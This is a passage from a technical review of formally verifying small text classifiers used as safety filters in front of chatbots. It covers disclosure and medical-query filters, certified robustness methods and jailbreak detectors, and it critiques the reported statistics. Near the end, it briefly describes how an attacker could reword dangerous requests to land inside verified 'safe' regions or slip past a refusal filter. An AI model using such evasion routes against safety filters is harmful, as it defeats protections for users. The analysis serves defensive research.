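| None | Always answers "positive" | 50% | 100% | 0 | 510 |

With the largest encoder, robust training removed 64 missed questions and added 322 false alarms. The classifier then labeled about two thirds of the negative sentences positive, and its accuracy dropped from 92% to 67%. Casadio and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed questions, because missing a question could break the law. They call the largest encoder with robust training a great choice for anyone who wants high recall and doesn't need verification, but recommend against it for verification because of its low precision. Calling it a great choice seems too generous, since the classifier in the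 bottom row has even higher recall.

The useless classifier in the bottom row would have a verifiability of 100%, because the group verifies only positive regions. Its precision is 50% only because the test set is balanced, and would be 1% if one message in a hundred asked about the chatbot's identity. Robust training rewards labeling more messages as positive, and neither verifiability nor recall would show that a classifier did this too often.

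Robust training does help, most clearly on altered test sentences. With the smallest encoder and ordinary training, the disclosure classifier found only 71.86% of the variants of positive test sentences, and robust training raised this to 94.66%. Some of the gain is probably spurious. If the annotators' rejection rates hold for these variants too, 6–10% of them are no longer positive, and a classifier that labelled every variant correctly would have a measured recall of 90–94%. In that case, the robustly trained classifiers with larger encoders, which score about 99%, must label many of the failed paraphrases positive.

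The similarity filter raised precision only slightly, from 60.18% to 63.05% with the largest encoder and from 84.97% to 85.07% with the smallest. Either failed paraphrases were not the main cause of the false alarms, or the filter left most of those paraphrases in place.

The size of the boxes is another possible cause of the false alarms. The study reports that box volumes for the larger encoders are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude greater than for the smallest, which in 30 dimensions makes a box roughly 50 to 70 times as wide. Some of this difference may only reflect the scale of the embeddings, just as a length is a larger number in centimetres than in metres. The study does not report how wide the boxes are relative to the distance to the nearest negative sentences, which is the comparison that matters. If the larger encoders' boxes extend further into the space where negative sentences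 lie, training on their worst points would produce false alarms of this kind.

Precision fell much less for medical queries. With the smallest encoder, it dropped from 95.23% to 93.35% while recall rose from 93.25% to 97.36%. With the largest, precision dropped from 93.25% to 86.03%. The smaller losses fit the earlier explanation that few negative sentences in this dataset resemble medical queries, so a classifier can label more sentences positive without mislabeling many negatives.

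Training on boxes around negative sentences as well would penalise the classifier for spreading the positive label too far. The group left these boxes out because the negative class is everything else and has no common meaning. But a box around one negative sentence and its variants doesn't need the whole class to share a meaning. "Do you like robots?" and its misspellings should all get the negative label, and a classifier that always answers "positive" would fail on every such box. The lost precision did not lead to more proofs either, since Marabou verified a smaller share of the boxes with the larger encoders than with the smallest.

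## Sentences with the wrong meaning inside verified regions

A failed paraphrase or a badly placed embedding matters only if it ends up in a region that someone relies on. In the last experiment of their 2025 study, Casadio and colleagues searched the boxes for sentences with the wrong meaning. They generated up to 16 variants of each negative sentence in both datasets, such as "Are you a chump?", using the same kinds of typing errors, word changes and Vicuna paraphrases as for the positive sentences. This produced 40,270 variants of negative disclosure sentences and 12,709 of non-medical ones. They embedded these variants and counted how many fell into boxes meant only for positive sentences.

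### The final results

The table gives results for boxes drawn around all the variants of a positive sentence, with Marabou as the verifier. "Filtered" means the group first removed variants whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. The group also tested the ordinary classifiers on filtered boxes.

| Task | Encoder | Training | Regions verified | Positive variants inside | Regions with a negative variant | Negative variants inside |
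|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 22 million | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% | 1 | 27 |
| Disclosure | 22 million | Robust | 15.92% | 19.00% | 1 | 72 |
| Disclosure | 22 million | Robust, filtered | 21.89% | 21.65% | 3 | 101 |
| Disclosure | 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 1.3 billion | Robust, filtered | 11.27% | 12.80% | 2 | 27 |
| Disclosure | 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 0.35% | 0.42% | 0 | 0 |
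| Disclosure | 2.7 billion | Robust, filtered | 11.63% | 13.52% | 1 | 18 |
| Medical | 22 million | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | 22 million | Robust | 70.61% | 70.05% | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | 22 million | Robust, filtered | 73.47% | 70.60% | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 11.02% | 13.47% | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | 1.3 billion | Robust, filtered | 20.19% | 20.17% | 0 | 0 |
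| Medical | 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 13.44% | 16.03% | 0 | 0 |
| Medical | 2.7 billion | Robust, filtered | 24.92% | 25.48% | 0 | 0 |

The best disclosure classifier had a verifiability of 21.89% and a generalisability of 21.65%, and 3 of its 3,400 regions contained a variant of a negative sentence. The best medical-query classifier reached 73.47% and 70.6%, and none of its 989 regions contained such a variant.

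Verifiability was lower than in the earlier experiments, where it reached 45.12% for word boxes around disclosure questions and 82.24% for Polyjuice boxes around medical queries. A box that also contains Vicuna's paraphrases is usually larger. The group had concluded from the earlier experiments that boxes around stronger variants are easier to verify, but these results suggest the opposite.

For the classifier with three bad regions, Casadio and colleagues list some of the sentences with the wrong meaning. These include "You a liar" and "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". Dropping the first word of "Are you a robot?" gives "You a robot", which differs from each of these insults by one word. The proof guarantees that the classifier will classify the insults as questions about the chatbot's identity.

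The researchers blame some of the errors on the dataset. For example, "are robot you you a" is labeled negative because it is ungrammatical, but the researchers' own rules scramble positive questions into similar strings, and those count as positive. If a negative sentence like this falls inside a region, its label may be wrong.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but small. Negative variants appeared in five of the table's 14 rows, all for disclosure, and in at most 0.09% of the regions. Those regions could in theory be removed. They soundly recommend that every study of this kind report the embedding error, but the evidence that the problem is small is weaker than it looks.

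### Three errors among the verified regions

The 0.09% figure is 3 divided by 3,400, the total number of disclosure regions, but the 3 seems to include only verified regions. The ordinary classifier and the one trained on filtered boxes use the same encoder and boxes, yet the first has one bad region and the second has three. The boxes' contents don't depend on the classifier, so the difference must come from which boxes Marabou verified.

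The relevant share is therefore three out of about 744 verified regions, or 0.4%. (The numbers of variants imply 2,890 disclosure regions instead of 3,400, which would make the share 0.5%.) For the ordinary classifier with the smallest encoder, the share is one out of about 87, or 1.1%. The zeros for the ordinary disclosure classifiers with larger encoders are very weak evidence, because Marabou verified only about 12 regions for each. Even if a fifth of such regions contained a negative variant, a sample of 12 regions would contain no negative variants about 7% of the time.

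The number of bad regions also doesn't show how many negative variants each one contains. The three bad regions contained 101 negative variants. With unfiltered boxes, one region contained 72. Each negative sentence has at most 16 variants, so that region contained variants of at least five sentences.

The verified regions of the best disclosure classifier contained 9,530 positive variants and 101 negative ones, so about 1% of the known variants inside them had the wrong meaning. The share could be much higher in use, because the experiment had about as many negative variants as positive ones, while few real messages ask about a chatbot's identity. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages did, and both kinds of message fell into verified regions at the same rates as in the experiment, the regions would contain about 217 of those questions and about 248 other messages. More than half of the messages in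 the regions would then have the wrong meaning. The real share would probably be lower, because Gros and colleagues chose many of the negative sentences for their resemblance to the positive ones.

Removing the three bad regions would eliminate all 101 known intruders, but it would only withdraw the claim about those regions. The classifier would still label "You a chump" positive until someone retrained it. Removing the regions also wouldn't show how many of the remaining ones contain negative sentences outside the list. To estimate that, the group could use half of the negative sentences to find and remove bad regions, then count how many of the remaining regions contain sentences from the other half.

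### Negative sentences the classifier had already seen

The search appears to have used mostly negative sentences from the classifiers' own training data. The study lists 14,450 negative disclosure variants with typing errors, five per sentence, which implies 2,890 original sentences. The disclosure dataset has the same number of negative sentences outside its test set, and 2,380 of them were for training. For the medical dataset, the same calculation gives 1,052 non-medical sentences, which appears to be the number in its training set.

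Searching only negative sentences from the training set makes errors harder to find. A classifier labels every point in a verified region positive, so a negative sentence that it labels correctly cannot be in a verified region. The classifier was trained to label these sentences correctly, so new negative sentences would probably fall inside verified regions more often. Searching the 510 negative disclosure sentences in the test set would have been fairer.

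The embedding error is also not a good test of the encoder, because the group measured it only over verified boxes. Suppose an encoder put hundreds of negative sentences into the boxes and the classifier labelled them all correctly. None of the boxes containing them could pass verification, so verifiability would fall while the embedding error stayed at zero. Casadio and colleagues present the embedding error as a practical way to measure the quality of encoders, but for that it would have to cover all the boxes, including those Marabou did not verify.

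Counting sentences with the wrong meaning only inside verified regions is a reasonable way to judge whether a proof can be trusted, but a low count doesn't mean that the classifier raises few false alarms. The best disclosure classifier in the table labels about 17% of the negative test sentences positive, as calculated from its precision and recall. Only 0.25% of the negative variants fell into its verified regions, so nearly all of its false alarms must occur outside those regions.

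Only about 12.5% of the negative word variants passed the similarity filter, which is suspiciously low but probably doesn't affect the search. A few missing variants could have led the group to compare the rest with the wrong originals. The other three sets of word variants have exactly six per sentence, but this one has 17,309, which is 31 short of six each. If the program paired variants with originals by position, one missing variant would have shifted every later pair. This would also explain why all three encoders rejected nearly the same share. In that case the variants themselves are sound, and the error didn't affect the search because it used all 40,270 negative variants without filtering.

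### Generalisability measured on the variants that drew the boxes

In the earlier experiments, generalisability was measured over all the boxes, including those that failed verification. Here it changes with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same, so it must count only the verified ones. This measure is more useful because generalisability should show how many rewordings the proofs cover.

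The problem is that the group seems to have tested the boxes on the same variants it used to draw them. The study reports generalisability as a share of 44,013 disclosure variants and 15,530 medical ones, which are exactly the numbers the group generated for drawing the boxes. A second set could easily have had the same number of typing errors, since the rules make a fixed number per sentence. But Vicuna returned a varying number of usable paraphrases (12,223 for disclosure questions), so a second run would be unlikely to produce the same total.

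A box contains every point used to draw it, so if Marabou had verified all the unfiltered boxes, generalisability would have been 100%, even if no other sentence fell into any of them. For the same reason, when Marabou verifies 70% of the boxes, about 70% of the variants are inside a verified box. This would explain why the two percentages are so close in almost every row of the table.

The study's counts allow a more exact check. The number of variants that had to be inside verified boxes is roughly the share of boxes that were verified times the number of variants used to draw all the boxes. The table compares this estimate with the reported count for the smallest encoder after robust training.

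| Boxes | Variants that had to be inside (estimate) | Variants reported inside |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, unfiltered | 7,007 | 8,361 |
| Disclosure, filtered | 8,338 | 9,530 |
| Medical, unfiltered | 10,966 | 10,879 |
| Medical, filtered | 10,979 | 10,964 |

For medical queries, the estimates are within 1% of the reported counts, so the 70.6% is almost no evidence that a verified box held any variant it was not drawn around. Verified boxes may have slightly fewer variants than average, which could explain the small shortfalls.

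For disclosure questions in the unfiltered case, about 1,350 variants seem to have fallen into another question's verified box. That is roughly 3.7% of the approximately 37,000 variants from questions whose own box Marabou did not verify. This rate is closer than the reported 19% to what a test on unseen sentences would measure, although many of the questions are near-copies of each other.

The estimates also explain why generalisability rose from 19.00% to 21.65% even though filtering made the boxes smaller, a result that surprised Casadio and colleagues. They suggest that the boxes became more precise, which outweighed their loss of volume. A simpler explanation is that Marabou verified more of the boxes, and each newly verified box added its own variants to the count.

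The group argues that 21.65% is enough for a robust filter because the disclosure dataset contains many rewordings of the same question. This interpretation is generous, because such a filter, like the one the group proposes for serious and critical medical queries, would be useful only if the boxes caught wordings that nobody has listed.

The group could run a fair test with the sentences it already has by leaving out one variant of each question, redrawing the box around the others, and checking whether the missing variant falls inside. Many variants would probably fall outside. A box in 30 dimensions has 60 limits, each set by one of at most 17 points, so a point sets at least 3.5 limits on average. Removing a variant that sets even one limit usually moves that side of the box inward, leaving the variant outside. The 370 sentences that Gros and colleagues collected from crowdworkers would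 be a harder test, because people wrote them without seeing the boxes.

### Paraphrases that lost their meaning

The embedding error also misses paraphrases of positive sentences that changed the meaning, because the search looked only for variants of negative sentences and treated every variant of a positive sentence as positive. For example, Vicuna's "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" still counted as a positive variant. If it was in a verified region, it raised generalisability and left the embedding error unchanged.

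This could affect many regions, since roughly 60% of the unfiltered disclosure boxes would contain a failed paraphrase if failures were independent.

The share among verified regions is probably lower, because the similarity filter removed a third of these paraphrases, leaving about 2.8 per question. If it removed them regardless of meaning, 20% of the rest would be failures, and about 47% of the boxes would still contain at least one. If it removed all the failed ones, no box would contain any.

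Verification also excludes some of the affected boxes, because the proof fails if the classifier gives a negative label to a paraphrase that changed the meaning. But robust training makes this less likely, because it teaches the classifier to label every point in the box positive, including the failed paraphrase. Failed paraphrases may also stretch a box and make it harder to verify, so the boxes that pass may contain fewer of them.

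These effects could greatly reduce the share, but it would have to be very low to match the study's figure. If only 5% of the verified disclosure regions contained a failed paraphrase, that would be 32 to 37 regions, more than ten times the three the group reports. The group could get a first estimate by checking how many of the 10 and 12 paraphrases the annotators rejected were in verified regions.

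The question about a computer with feelings, in which Vicuna changed "you" to "it", is one of the study's examples of an intruder, but it may be a failed paraphrase. The study lists the original as negative here but labels it positive in the human evaluation. If the positive label is right, the count includes a failed paraphrase and the group's description of the count is incomplete. The negative label is doubtful, because the question seems to be about what the chatbot is.

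### What finding no medical errors can show

The group found none of its 12,709 non-medical variants in a verified medical region. Twelve variants of one sentence are mostly near-copies, so if one is far from every medical box, the others probably are too. It is therefore safer to treat only the 1,052 original sentences as independent chances to find one. If a share p of non-medical sentences had a variant in a verified medical region, the chance of finding none among 1,052 would be (1 − p)^1052. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the true share is probably below that.

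Treating all 12,709 variants as independent would give a limit of about 0.02%, which is over ten times stricter than the data support. The evidence is even weaker for paraphrases, because only 1,137 of the non-medical variants came from Vicuna, and the rest were typing errors and changed words. The group asked Vicuna for five paraphrases at a time, so the 1,137 paraphrases may have come from as few as 228 sentences, which would raise the limit to about 1.3%.

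Both limits apply only to negative sentences like the ones in the search, which were random Reddit questions that the classifier had seen in training. Most of them probably had nothing to do with health. If the test set has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the classifier correctly rejects about 93% of non-medical test sentences. None of these rejected sentences could have been in a verified region.

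Some errors would remain even with a perfect encoder. "Help with a mole" is one of the medical queries, graded serious, but a gardener could type the same words about the animal. Both messages would have the same embedding, so no region could contain one without the other. The dataset's label is right for a post on a medical forum, but a chatbot would need the rest of the conversation to tell which meaning was intended, and the classifier receives only one sentence.

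### When a wrong sentence is a nuisance and when it is dangerous

Whether a sentence with the wrong meaning inside a verified region does harm depends on what the system does in response to the region's label. Casadio and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car, for which mistaking a 20 mph sign for a 60 mph sign is more dangerous than the reverse.

The group's introduction gives "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" as an example of a medical query. Suppose an encoder places it close to "Is it safe to serve these olives with a glass of wine?" and both fall into one region. If a verifier proves the region medical, the filter is certain to stop both questions, and the person asking about olives gets a needless refusal. If it proves the region non-medical, the filter is certain to let both through, and the chatbot may give dangerous advice about the painkillers.

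The group verified only regions of the class that the filter should catch. Within such a region, the classifier cannot miss a medical query or a question about the chatbot's identity, so any mistake must be a false alarm. The proof does not rule out missed questions outside the verified regions, and more than three quarters of the disclosure boxes were not verified.

A proof that the classifier labels a whole region safe guarantees that the filter won't block harmless requests there, which helps ordinary users. It doesn't guarantee that everything in the region is harmless, because the verifier doesn't check what the sentences mean. The classifier would let a dangerous request in the region through with or without the proof. Robust training, however, can cause this mistake when a paraphrase of a harmless request has become dangerous, because training on the box that contains the paraphrase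 teaches the classifier to let it through.

An attacker who knew the encoder and the limits of a verified safe region could also reword a dangerous request until its embedding fell inside, where the classifier is guaranteed to pass it. If the filter were instead proven to catch every request in a region, the attacker would have to stay outside that region, where neither outcome is guaranteed.

To rely on safe regions, an operator would therefore need to search for sentences with the wrong meaning on a much larger scale than this study did. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous requests falls into such a region would require testing about 30,000 independent dangerous requests and finding none inside. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those tested, and an attacker would look for others.

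## Other ways of certifying classifiers that screen text for safety

Boxes around paraphrases are one of several possible regions. Other researchers have proved that a text classifier gives the same answer when every word's vector changes slightly, when words from a list replace the original ones, or when a few words change in any way. They call such a guarantee about one input a certificate.

### A ball around the word vectors

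Many older classifiers turn each word into a vector and read these vectors one at a time. The simplest region lets every coordinate of every vector move by up to a small radius δ. If the words of a text have the vectors u₁, …, u_T, the statement to prove is:

for every u′ with |u′ₜⱼ − uₜⱼ| ≤ δ at every word t and coordinate j, N(u′) = N(u).

Researchers call this region a ball, although with this measure of distance it is a cube. In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) certified recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward from word to word. One of their tests used a public collection of toxic comments, with its six toxicity categories merged into one. Their method encloses the possible inputs in a zonotope and passes that shape through the network. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), this preserves correlations between variables that an earlier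 method lost.

*RNN-Guard* (2023), which presents a rival method for handling changes to many words at once, also trained networks with Cert-RNN. On a different dataset, one small network gave provably correct answers for only 0.69% of the texts at a radius of 0.03. Training ran out of time or memory for several larger networks.

Long texts are hard for these methods because uncertainty can build up with every word. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied this in a very small toxic-comment classifier whose memory consists of eight numbers. At each word, the classifier multiplies its memory by a matrix A and adds the new word's vector multiplied by a matrix B. If r is the largest uncertainty in any of the eight numbers, then

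r(t) ≤ ‖A‖ · r(t−1) + δ‖B‖,

where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ is the same for B. With ordinary training, ‖A‖ was 1.091, and the bound after 64 words is about 2,900 times δ‖B‖. A penalty during training brought ‖A‖ down to 0.999, which reduces the bound to 62 times δ‖B‖.

At a radius of 0.0001, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments that had a certificate from 41% to 59%. For toxic comments alone, the share rose from 24.2% to 58.8%, but the sample was tiny, as these percentages match 8 out of 33 comments and 20 out of 34. The radius is also smaller than the typical distance between a word and its misspelling, so the certified region probably contains no text except the original, as with the smallest cubes around disclosure questions.

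Thapliyal also built a larger detector for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards), but the proof doesn't extend to it. A plain linear classifier on the average of the word vectors detected harmful prompts at least as well and is easier to certify. If every word vector moves by at most δ per coordinate, so does their average, and the earlier formula for a linear rule on a cube gives the lowest possible score. Thapliyal is therefore mistaken in writing that this classifier can't be certified at any radius.

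### A list of allowed substitutions

The second kind of certificate starts from strings instead of distances. For each position i in a text x, someone lists the words S(x, i) that may stand there, including the original word. If y is the correct label, the statement is:

for every text x′ with x′ᵢ in S(x, i) at every position i, N(x′) = y.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Certification had to cover every version of a review that word substitutions could produce, with a median of 10³¹ versions per review. If 103 words in a review have one alternative each, the review has 2¹⁰³ versions, or about 10³¹.

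Jia and colleagues drew a separate box around the vectors of the allowed words at each position instead of listing the versions. If "you" may become "u", and "robot" may become "bot" or "machine", then "are you a robot" has 2 × 3 = 6 versions. Drawing the boxes takes only the vectors of the seven allowed words, and every combination of those words lies inside the boxes. The method then bounds the network's output as an incomplete verifier does.

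As with the boxes around paraphrases, certification can fail because of points that don't correspond to any text. If it succeeds, the certificate covers every listed string and the whole classifier, from the words to the label, whereas the proofs of Casadio and colleagues leave out the encoder.

Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 reviews in two ways. They searched for a misclassified version of each review, which gives an upper limit on the share of reviews the classifier gets right in every version, because the search may miss errors. They also computed certificates, which give a lower limit. The table shows the results for their best type of network.

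| Training | No error found by the search | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained to improve the certified bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the third classifier, the two limits are nearly equal, so the certificates missed almost nothing. They took 5 seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the search took over three hours. The tradeoff was that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

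Whether a text keeps its correct label after word substitutions depends on the lists of allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues took up to eight close neighbours of each word from a set of word vectors built to keep opposites apart, and used a language model to remove substitutions that sounded unnatural. They relied on an earlier study in which people had judged that similar substitutions kept the label. They allowed substitutes for the original word but not substitutes of those substitutes, because small differences add up. When they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included both "good" and "terrible".

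A substitution list also has to suit the task. Replacing "you" with "it" may not affect a film review's label, but it can change that of a disclosure question. Single-word substitutions also cannot turn "Are you a robot?" into "Is there a person at the other end?", so the method leaves out most of the rephrasings that the disclosure experiments tried to include. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extended the approach to single characters, which covers some typing errors.

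Classifier size was a harder limit. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to use with a model as large as BERT. That study used randomised smoothing instead and certified 76.45% of film reviews from the same collection.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and counts the answers, without analysing the network itself. In the version that *CluCERT* (2025) describes, the alterations replace some words with similar ones, and the most common answer becomes the result. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to a single run of the original classifier.

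The most informative results for prompt-safety classifiers come from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They turned language models into detectors of harmful prompts by giving them suitable instructions. Let g(x) be the probability that the detector flags a noisy copy of the prompt x. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if g(x) reaches a threshold τ. The certificate states, with 99% confidence:

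for every x′ that differs from x in at most d tokens, g(x′) ≥ τ.

A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability β, and x′ differs from x in d tokens. With probability βᵈ the noise hides all d of them, and then copies of x and x′ look the same. In the worst case the detector flags no other copies of x′, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, the noise hides both in 1% of the copies. If the detector flags 99.5% of the copies of the original prompt, it is guaranteed to flag only at least 0.5% of the copies of the altered one. A majority vote would be useless here because even a single changed token remains visible in 90% of the copies, so the guarantee cannot exceed 10%.

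Chen and colleagues therefore set τ at 0.000046, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Even so, no detector can be certified for more than four changed tokens with this amount of masking, because 0.1⁵ is below τ. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gives nearly the same bound when the vocabulary is large.

With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful prompts. Three smaller open models averaged between 1.02 and 1.86. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens one could change in each prompt without any chance of removing its harmful meaning. These estimates averaged 2.12, so GPT-4o's average radius was close to the largest one could reasonably ask for on these short prompts.

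When Chen and colleagues lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best average guarantee for Llama-3-8B with random replacement was only 6.62. The bound uses just the rate at which the detector flags noisy copies of the original prompt, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method could guarantee more from that rate alone.

Limiting the number of changed tokens doesn't limit which words change. A certificate for even one change around "Are you a robot?" would guarantee that the smoothed classifier mislabels "Are you a doctor?" This is the same kind of error as an unrelated sentence inside a verified box, except that here anyone can write the sentence down. The certificate also doesn't cover added or deleted tokens, such as an extra word.

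The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless prompt is flagged if even a tiny share of its noisy copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a standard benchmark, but they point out that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. A filter would need about 100,000 noisy copies, none of them flagged, to establish with 99% confidence that a prompt is below the threshold. When Chen and colleagues recalculated some of their results with higher thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average radius fell to zero.

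Each certificate used a million noisy copies of its prompt, and the 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If errors were independent and each certificate had the maximum 1% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 was wrong.

Some harmful messages combine an image and a text that are harmless separately. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certified LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for such combinations, against small changes to the image together with tokens added at the end of the text. The test set was 400 memes that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe only when image and text were combined. The certificates covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, and almost none held for five or more. When the text could be changed anywhere, the average fell to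 0.33 tokens.

These averages come from a subset of 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods could certify something. An average over all the memes would probably be lower. Each certificate took about 500 seconds on an H100, a processor for AI data centres, with only 10,000 noisy copies.

### Boxes around the hidden states of toxic sentences

Kezins and colleagues came closest to repeating the disclosure experiments with a modern safety classifier. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful text, then took the last hidden state for each of 10,000 toxic sentences. This is the list of numbers that the model passes to its final layer, so it plays the part of an embedding. They adapted the rotated boxes from ANTONIO, drawing one around all the sentences and, in a second test, one around each cluster. For a box H, the statement is:

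for every point x in H, σ(w·x + b) > τ,

where σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. Because σ always rises with the score, checking the worst corner is still enough, and it takes almost no time even for an 8-billion-parameter model. The proof covers only the final layer, and the rest of the model takes the place of the unverified encoder.

Verification failed for all three models, whether the study used one box or several. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have safety holes that ordinary testing can't rule out. But they also found that some of the toxic sentences they had used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold they tried, so running the classifiers on the 10,000 sentences would have revealed these holes without drawing any boxes. The study gives one result for each set of cluster boxes, so some individual boxes may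 have passed.

Proving the harmful label throughout the single box for GPT-2 might have been worse than failing to prove it, because the proof would have guaranteed a false alarm for every harmless sentence inside. The box contained 83% of new toxic sentences, but its precision was only 56%. Between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless test sentences also lay inside, depending on how one reads the study's definition of precision.

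For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of new toxic sentences. Kezins and colleagues think the larger model spreads harmful sentences over a wider area. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the drop. With 9,900 sentences in the box, a new one has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside it in any one dimension. If the dimensions were independent, the box would contain about 86% of new sentences for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 dimensions, and 44% for Llama, which has 4,096.

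Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the hidden states, and calculated how much of each fitted distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed toxic sentences against false alarms, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted curves and do not guarantee how any particular sentence will be classified. On 100 actual toxic sentences, the same classifiers caught 85, 100 and 86, respectively. For BERT, which had a single curve, the calculation requires only the average and spread of the sentences' scores. Counting how many of the 10,000 scores exceed the threshold would measure the share more directly.

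### Coverage, meaning and model size

The table compares these methods with the boxes around paraphrases.

| Method | What a certificate covers | What it assumes about meaning | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around a sentence's variants (Casadio and colleagues) | Every point in the box | The variants keep the label, and the encoder puts no sentence with another label in the box | A classifier with about 4,200 parameters; the encoder is outside the proof |
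| Ball around word vectors (Du and colleagues; Thapliyal) | Every small shift of the word vectors | Words with nearby vectors can replace each other without changing the label | Small recurrent networks |
| Listed substitutions (Jia and colleagues) | Every text made from the listed words | Every combination of listed words keeps the label | Small networks; the bounds are too loose for BERT |
| Randomised smoothing (Chen and colleagues; Delattre and colleagues) | Every text within a certain number of token changes, with 99% confidence and only for the vote | So few changes cannot alter the correct label | Any size, including GPT-4o, at the cost of thousands to a million runs per certificate |
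| Box around hidden states (Kezins and colleagues) | Every point in the box, though no configuration passed | The box contains only harmful sentences | The final layer of a model with 8 billion parameters |

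## What a verified classifier would add in front of a chatbot

Verifiers cannot handle the language model behind a chatbot, so Casadio and colleagues propose putting a small verified classifier in front of it as a filter. Messages it labels positive would go to a tightly controlled rule-based system, which could answer a disclosure question with a fixed sentence such as "I am an AI system". The rest would go to the language model. The group describes this as future work and did not test it with a chatbot.

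### One query through the filter

Suppose a user types "Are you a ronot?" The encoder and the reduction step turn the message into 30 numbers, and the classifier computes a label from them. To check whether a proof applies, the system also compares the 30 numbers with the limits of every box. With 3,400 boxes, this takes at most 204,000 comparisons, which is much less computation than running the encoder.

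If a message's embedding lies in a verified region, the classifier is certain to label it positive and the user will get the fixed reply. This holds for any message that lands there, including "You a chump". If the embedding lies only in a box that failed verification, the classifier may label it either way. Outside all the boxes there is no guarantee, although the classifier will often still be right.

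Casadio and colleagues mention two ways to build the filter. The first uses only the verified regions and sends everything else to the language model. With the best disclosure classifier, this would catch 21.65% of the known variants, whereas the classifier alone catches about 94% of the variants of test questions. The researchers therefore prefer the second way, which uses the regions and the classifier together. They expect this to be more likely to detect a question.

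However, adding the verified regions to the classifier never changes the outcome, because the classifier already catches every question that lies in one of them.

The check could make a difference only in the boxes that failed verification. A developer could add a rule that any message landing in any box gets the fixed reply, whatever label the classifier gives it. The system would then give that reply throughout all 3,400 boxes, more than four times as many as Marabou verified, without needing a verifier. But it would also raise more false alarms, because the rule would override the classifier wherever it correctly rejects an unrelated sentence inside a box. Nobody knows how many more, since the group reported such sentences only for verified boxes.

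False alarms are a problem even without this rule. The best disclosure classifier labels about 17% of the negative test sentences positive. At that rate, if 1,000 of 100,000 messages asked about the chatbot's identity, the filter would catch about 990 of them but also send the fixed reply to about 17,000 others. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because many of the negative test sentences resemble disclosure questions. It would still make sense to add the disclosure to the chatbot's normal answer instead of replacing it, so that someone who asks "do you like robots?" also gets an answer.

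### Does the proof matter if the filter computes the label anyway?

The main objection to the proposal is that the proof doesn't help classify any individual query. The filter has to run the classifier on every message anyway, and knowing in advance that the label would be positive doesn't change it. If the classifier gets a question wrong, that question was outside the verified regions, so the proof could not have helped.

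The proof is useful when a developer has to decide whether to release the filter without knowing what users will type. It covers every sentence whose embedding falls in the verified region, including rare sentences and those written to make the filter fail, while a test covers only the sentences in it. This advantage can be decisive in other uses of neural networks, but here it depends on how many future questions will fall in verified regions.

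The measured coverage gives the reply little support, because both figures, 21.65% for disclosure questions and 70.6% for medical queries, come mostly from variants the group had used to draw the boxes. If new questions landed in verified boxes as often as disclosure variants land in another question's box (about 3.7%, as estimated earlier), the proofs would cover about 37 of every 1,000. The developer would have to rely on ordinary test results for the rest.

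To measure what share of real questions falls into verified regions, a developer needs a representative sample of them. But running the classifier on the same sample would measure its recall directly. If it labelled 940 of 1,000 questions correctly, the developer could expect a recall of about 94%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Learning that 37 of the 940 were in verified regions would hardly change that expectation.

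The proof would matter more if users were trying to get past the filter, because past questions would then be a poor guide to future ones. People who ask whether they are talking to a machine have no reason to evade the filter, but someone who wants medical advice from a chatbot that refuses to give it might reword the question several times. The proof guarantees that no wording inside the verified regions will get past the filter, though the user can keep trying until a wording falls outside them.

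Robust training has a clearer benefit than the proof. With the smallest encoder, it raised the disclosure classifier's recall on variants of test questions by more than 20 percentage points. A developer could use robust training without running a verifier.

### The demand for 100% recognition

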